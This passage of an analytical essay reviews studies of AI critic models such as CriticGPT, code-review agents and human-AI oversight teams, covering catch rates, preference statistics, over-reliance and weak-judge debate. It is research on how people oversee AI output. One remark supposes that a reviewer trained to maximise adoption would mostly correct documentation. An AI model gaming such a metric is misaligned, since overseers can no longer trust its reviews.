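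Their comparison between agents and people is more worrying, because it applies the same measure to both. The gap was almost as large for suggestions about defects, where developers adopted 16.7% of the agents' suggestions and 53.7% of the human ones. Agents also suggested code in 57% of the conversations they started, compared with 21% for people. One would expect this from reviewers that favour recall over precision, although human reviewers may have other advantages, such as knowing the project or having the authority to block a change.

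Adoption is a poor measure of correctness, however. Zhong and colleagues read 383 discussions of agent suggestions that developers had not adopted. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of these cases. In another 24.0%, the developer had applied a different fix, so the agent may well have found a real problem. Similarly, Cynthia and colleagues found that in 114 of 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved.

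A high resolution rate can also mislead, because some comments are much easier to act on than others. Functional defects accounted for 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but 18.1% of Copilot's, and another 19.8% of Copilot's were about documentation. Codex may therefore be the better bug finder even though Copilot has the higher resolution rate. A company that trained its reviewer to maximise adoption might get one that mostly corrects documentation.

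*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, by Chowdhury, Ferdous and two co-authors (2026), links noisy review comments to abandoned pull requests. Developers merged 45.2% of pull requests that only agents had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Among 98 abandoned pull requests with only agent reviews, 60% had mostly noisy comments, meaning that under a third of the comments mentioned a serious problem. But the researchers identified serious problems by keywords, and they did not measure noise in merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. People may also have left the abandoned pull requests unreviewed because nobody wanted them.

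Asking experts to judge the comments doesn't fully solve the problem either. Trębacz said that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Trębacz had the same difficulty with familiar code, and several times dismissed a comment from Codex, then found after an hour's work that it was right. An engineer with less time would have recorded the correct comment as a false alarm. Inserted bugs avoid this difficulty when measuring recall, but they don't help in judging the critic's other claims.

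## What the tests found for critics alone and for people using them

McAleese and colleagues compared critic models with people on code with inserted bugs. The people were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Their median reported experience with Python was five years, and their median time per critique was about fifty minutes. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English.

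According to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, CriticGPT caught about 85% of the bugs, while the contractors caught about 25%. Even ChatGPT, with only a prompt asking for a critique, caught many more bugs than the contractors. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

After reading the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the 60-point gap. The most important was that the contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes didn't know the Python library involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. Longer critiques tend to catch more bugs, so part of the gap probably comes from how soon the contractors stopped looking. The contractors also made far fewer false claims than the models.

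CriticGPT had also trained on bugs of the same kind, which gave it an advantage. On the other hand, contractors had been asked to submit only bugs that a critic sometimes missed, and nobody removed the bugs that people found easy. ChatGPT also beat the contractors without training on inserted bugs, so much of the gap is probably real. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models. Their contractors represent the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, which is the right comparison for OpenAI's purpose but is weak evidence of how the models compare with expert programmers.

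To estimate how much critique training helped, the researchers compared critics and ChatGPT models of several sizes. Larger models missed fewer bugs. The researchers extended ChatGPT's trend and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the critic trained with reinforcement learning alone. They call this extrapolation naive. It assumes that the trend holds over a very wide range, and it applies only to inserted bugs. On detected bugs, the same critic could be less comprehensive than production ChatGPT, so a similar estimate might look much less impressive.

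Critics now work on much larger tasks. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug later confirmed by people. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Scores fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, where bugs more often depended on the rest of the project.

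The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before accepting the change, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The second group had got past human review, so these bugs are closer than inserted or detected bugs to the errors OpenAI most wanted CriticGPT to find. But the agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that reviewers had caught, which suggests that people could still catch bugs it misses.

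### Preferences on detected bugs

Detected bugs are ChatGPT's own errors, so they are closer to what the critic is meant to find. For these bugs, McAleese and colleagues report how often raters preferred one source of critiques to another, counting a tie as half a win. The raters again didn't know where each critique came from.

| Comparison | First one preferred | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
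|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% | 58% to 67% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% | 56% to 65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% | 57% to 69% |

The paper gives 69% intervals, which extend about one standard error on either side of the estimate. The more common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, so it is almost twice as wide. For a person with CriticGPT, the margin grows from 2.4 points to about 4.6. At the 95% level, all three intervals still exclude 50%, the rate expected if raters had no preference.

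The researchers also express preferences as Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If two sources of critiques have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An 80% preference corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, and a 62.8% preference to about 91. The models' lead over people was therefore much smaller on detected bugs than on inserted ones. This is unsurprising because a contractor had already caught every detected bug.

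The paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement both include a preference rate of 63%, but for different comparisons. The abstract's figure is how often raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones, listed as 62.8% in the table. In the announcement, 63% is CriticGPT's preference rate over ChatGPT, 62.7% before rounding. OpenAI attributes that preference partly to CriticGPT's producing fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than ChatGPT. That wouldn't explain the preference over human critiques, because people produced fewer of both than CriticGPT did.

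The announcement's statement that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time" has also caused confusion. In *CriticGPT*, for example, heise online reported that people using the critic perform "60 percent better". The 60% is a preference rate, which doesn't measure the size of an improvement. A critique wins whether it is slightly clearer than the other or finds a security hole the other missed. The assisted person won about 60 of every 100 comparisons, 10 more than expected by chance.

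### What people added to the critic's work

Contractors working with CriticGPT started with a finished critique, which they could edit before submitting. They often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT alone. Their rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs fell between the two. These results are largely because the contractors mostly deleted comments, which can remove false claims but can't make a critique cover more problems.

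McAleese and colleagues nevertheless say that teams move beyond the "model-only" frontier, meaning the best combinations of comprehensiveness and false-claim rate that models achieved at any search setting. In an invented example, CriticGPT's long critiques are comprehensive 60% of the time and contain a false claim 50% of the time, while its short critiques score 50% and 35%. A team that scores 60% and 35% is as comprehensive as the long critiques and makes false claims only as often as the short ones.

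Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind read the same results less favourably, writing in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that CriticGPT could not help the human-AI team exceed the AI's own performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another paper on oversight, mentions only that raters using the critic caught more bugs than unassisted raters. The two statements are compatible because the first compares the team with the AI alone and the second compares it with people alone.

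Whether the team of contractor and CriticGPT beat CriticGPT alone depends on how much weight false claims are given. The team's critiques were no more comprehensive, but they did better on a measure combining comprehensiveness and false claims. Contractors' overall preferences should reflect both, since they had instructions to favour accurate critiques and avoid nitpicks, and those preferences show no advantage for the team. The team won 60.4% of comparisons against unassisted people, while CriticGPT won 62.8%. Under the Elo formula, this implies that raters would prefer CriticGPT to the team about 53% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that contractors reduced false claims without making the critiques clearly better overall.

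A smaller experiment on code review had similar results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs containing problems that the researchers had inserted. Some reviews started from scratch, while others started from a review by GPT-4 that the developer could edit. Developers given GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points on average and reported more issues in total, but the median share of inserted problems found was 50% in both groups. The median time was 42 minutes with GPT-4's review and 37 without it.

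GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of the inserted problems on average, so the developers added little to them. They concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on, whereas people who started from scratch looked at more varied parts of the code. In a third condition, developers received a review that identified every inserted problem, and they believed a model had written it. Their final reviews usually included all of the problems.

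Together with the CriticGPT results, this suggests that a team given a ready-made critique finds roughly what the critic finds. CriticGPT helped because it was much better than the contractors at finding bugs, and the GPT-4 reviews were not. But the GPT-4 experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, and most of the inserted problems concerned maintainability rather than incorrect behaviour. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished their own, which might preserve the variety of human reviews but would take longer.

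People may also make a good model's judgements worse. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants averaged 55% on their own and 71% after consulting a language model, but the model alone scored 75%. The paper also cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to beat both only when the people alone were better than the AI.

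### Letting people judge only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues found a way around this problem in fact-checking. Their AI rater, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web and judged whether a sentence from one of Gemini's answers was accurate. They sampled it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured confidence by the share of valid samples that agreed with it. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and a majority vote among people 80.6%.

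The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the people's majority vote otherwise. This gave people only 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. The gain over the whole set is therefore about

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. People improved the result even though they were worse than the AI overall, because they judged only the cases where they were better. The CriticGPT teams worked differently, with a contractor editing every critique whether or not the critic was likely to be right.

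Jain and colleagues also tried nine kinds of AI assistance on the uncertain sentences. Showing people search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. People with the evidence did better than unassisted people when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. In a further round, majority votes from people who saw the evidence brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

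People shown the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did much better than unassisted people when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. They over-relied on the AI, trusting it even when their own judgement would have been better.

A CriticGPT comment quotes a line of code and describes what is wrong with it, so it is closer to a verdict with reasoning than to plain evidence. Contractors deleted many comments and could run the code to check a claim. But a catch rate or an average rating doesn't show how often a false comment led someone to abandon a correct judgement. Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect critiques, as Jain and colleagues did, would help.

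The 91.3% should also be treated with caution, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, and they opened the round that produced the 91.3% to people who had already practised the task. In a later round, individuals' accuracy without assistance had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. OpenAI's contractors rate answers for a living, so a benefit measured when they first use a critic may not last either.

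### Answers that a contractor had rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT's existing training data. They had the version trained with reinforcement learning alone critique a large set of answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. When a critique reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Separately, second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

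It is tempting to conclude that critiques make people four times as good at finding errors, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, and the 6% is a share of all the "flawless" answers that someone rated again. The paper doesn't give the proportion that the critic flagged, which determines how many errors it finds in total. For 1,000 "flawless" answers, the possibilities look like this:

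| Method | Answers people review | Serious problems confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Second rating of every answer | 1,000 | 60 |
| Critic flags 10% | 100 | 24 |
| Critic flags 25% | 250 | 60 |
| Critic flags 50% | 500 | 120 |

The critic finds four times as many problems per review in every row, but it finds more problems overall only if it flags over a quarter of the answers. Needing fewer reviews is still valuable because people take a long time over each one. The researchers could save more reviews by choosing the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest. Doing so raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinations.

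The experiment doesn't show how much the critiques helped people once they were looking at an answer. The flagged answers were probably worse than average, so a second contractor might have marked down more than 6% without any help. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false criticism, and these answers had no inserted bug to check the criticism against. To separate these effects, OpenAI could have had one group review the flagged answers with critiques and another review them without. Still, McAleese and colleagues report that the critic found hundreds of errors in this data, which is encouraging because its critique training was all about code.

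### Competition code

Most of these tests measure the quality of critiques, but RLHF depends on people choosing the better answer. McAleese and colleagues tested that choice directly with programming competition problems, where a set of tests shows which programs work. They gave contractors two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run the code.

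The critiques helped contractors only slightly, and the improvement could have been chance. Contractors became much less accurate as the problems got harder. The critic was an early GPT-4-sized model that wrote one critique per solution, without the search procedure, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from the final CriticGPT.

The researchers suspect the critic had too little computing power compared with what went into finding the solutions. ChatGPT rarely solved problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, so the researchers had to sample it many times to get a program that passed. The critic had one attempt to find what was wrong with the program that failed. A model that needs a hundred attempts to solve a problem may well understand it too poorly to explain, on its first try, why a plausible solution is wrong. The researchers did not test whether more computing power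 would have fixed this.

The result is worrying because these problems resemble the ones scalable oversight is meant for, where a person has difficulty judging the answer and the model that produced it can't reliably judge it either. The short time limit and the ban on running code make the test harsher than OpenAI's ordinary reviewing, where contractors had more time and better tools. But this is also the paper's most direct test of whether critiques improve the choices that RLHF learns from.

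*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, used AI judges in place of people to study when a critic is useful on such problems. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution was correct, either after seeing only the stronger model's defence of it or after also seeing objections from an independent critic. On competition code, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 14 points for one of three pairs of models and made almost no difference for the other two. A single critique worked as well as a longer debate.

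The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked its objections. In the successful pair, the judge had done some checking of its own in 98% of the cases it got right with the critic present, compared with 31% and 53% in the other pairs. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, wrongly stated that the code had a special case for n = 0, and rejected the objection. Running the program once would have shown the error, but the judge couldn't run it, and neither could OpenAI's contractors in the competition test.
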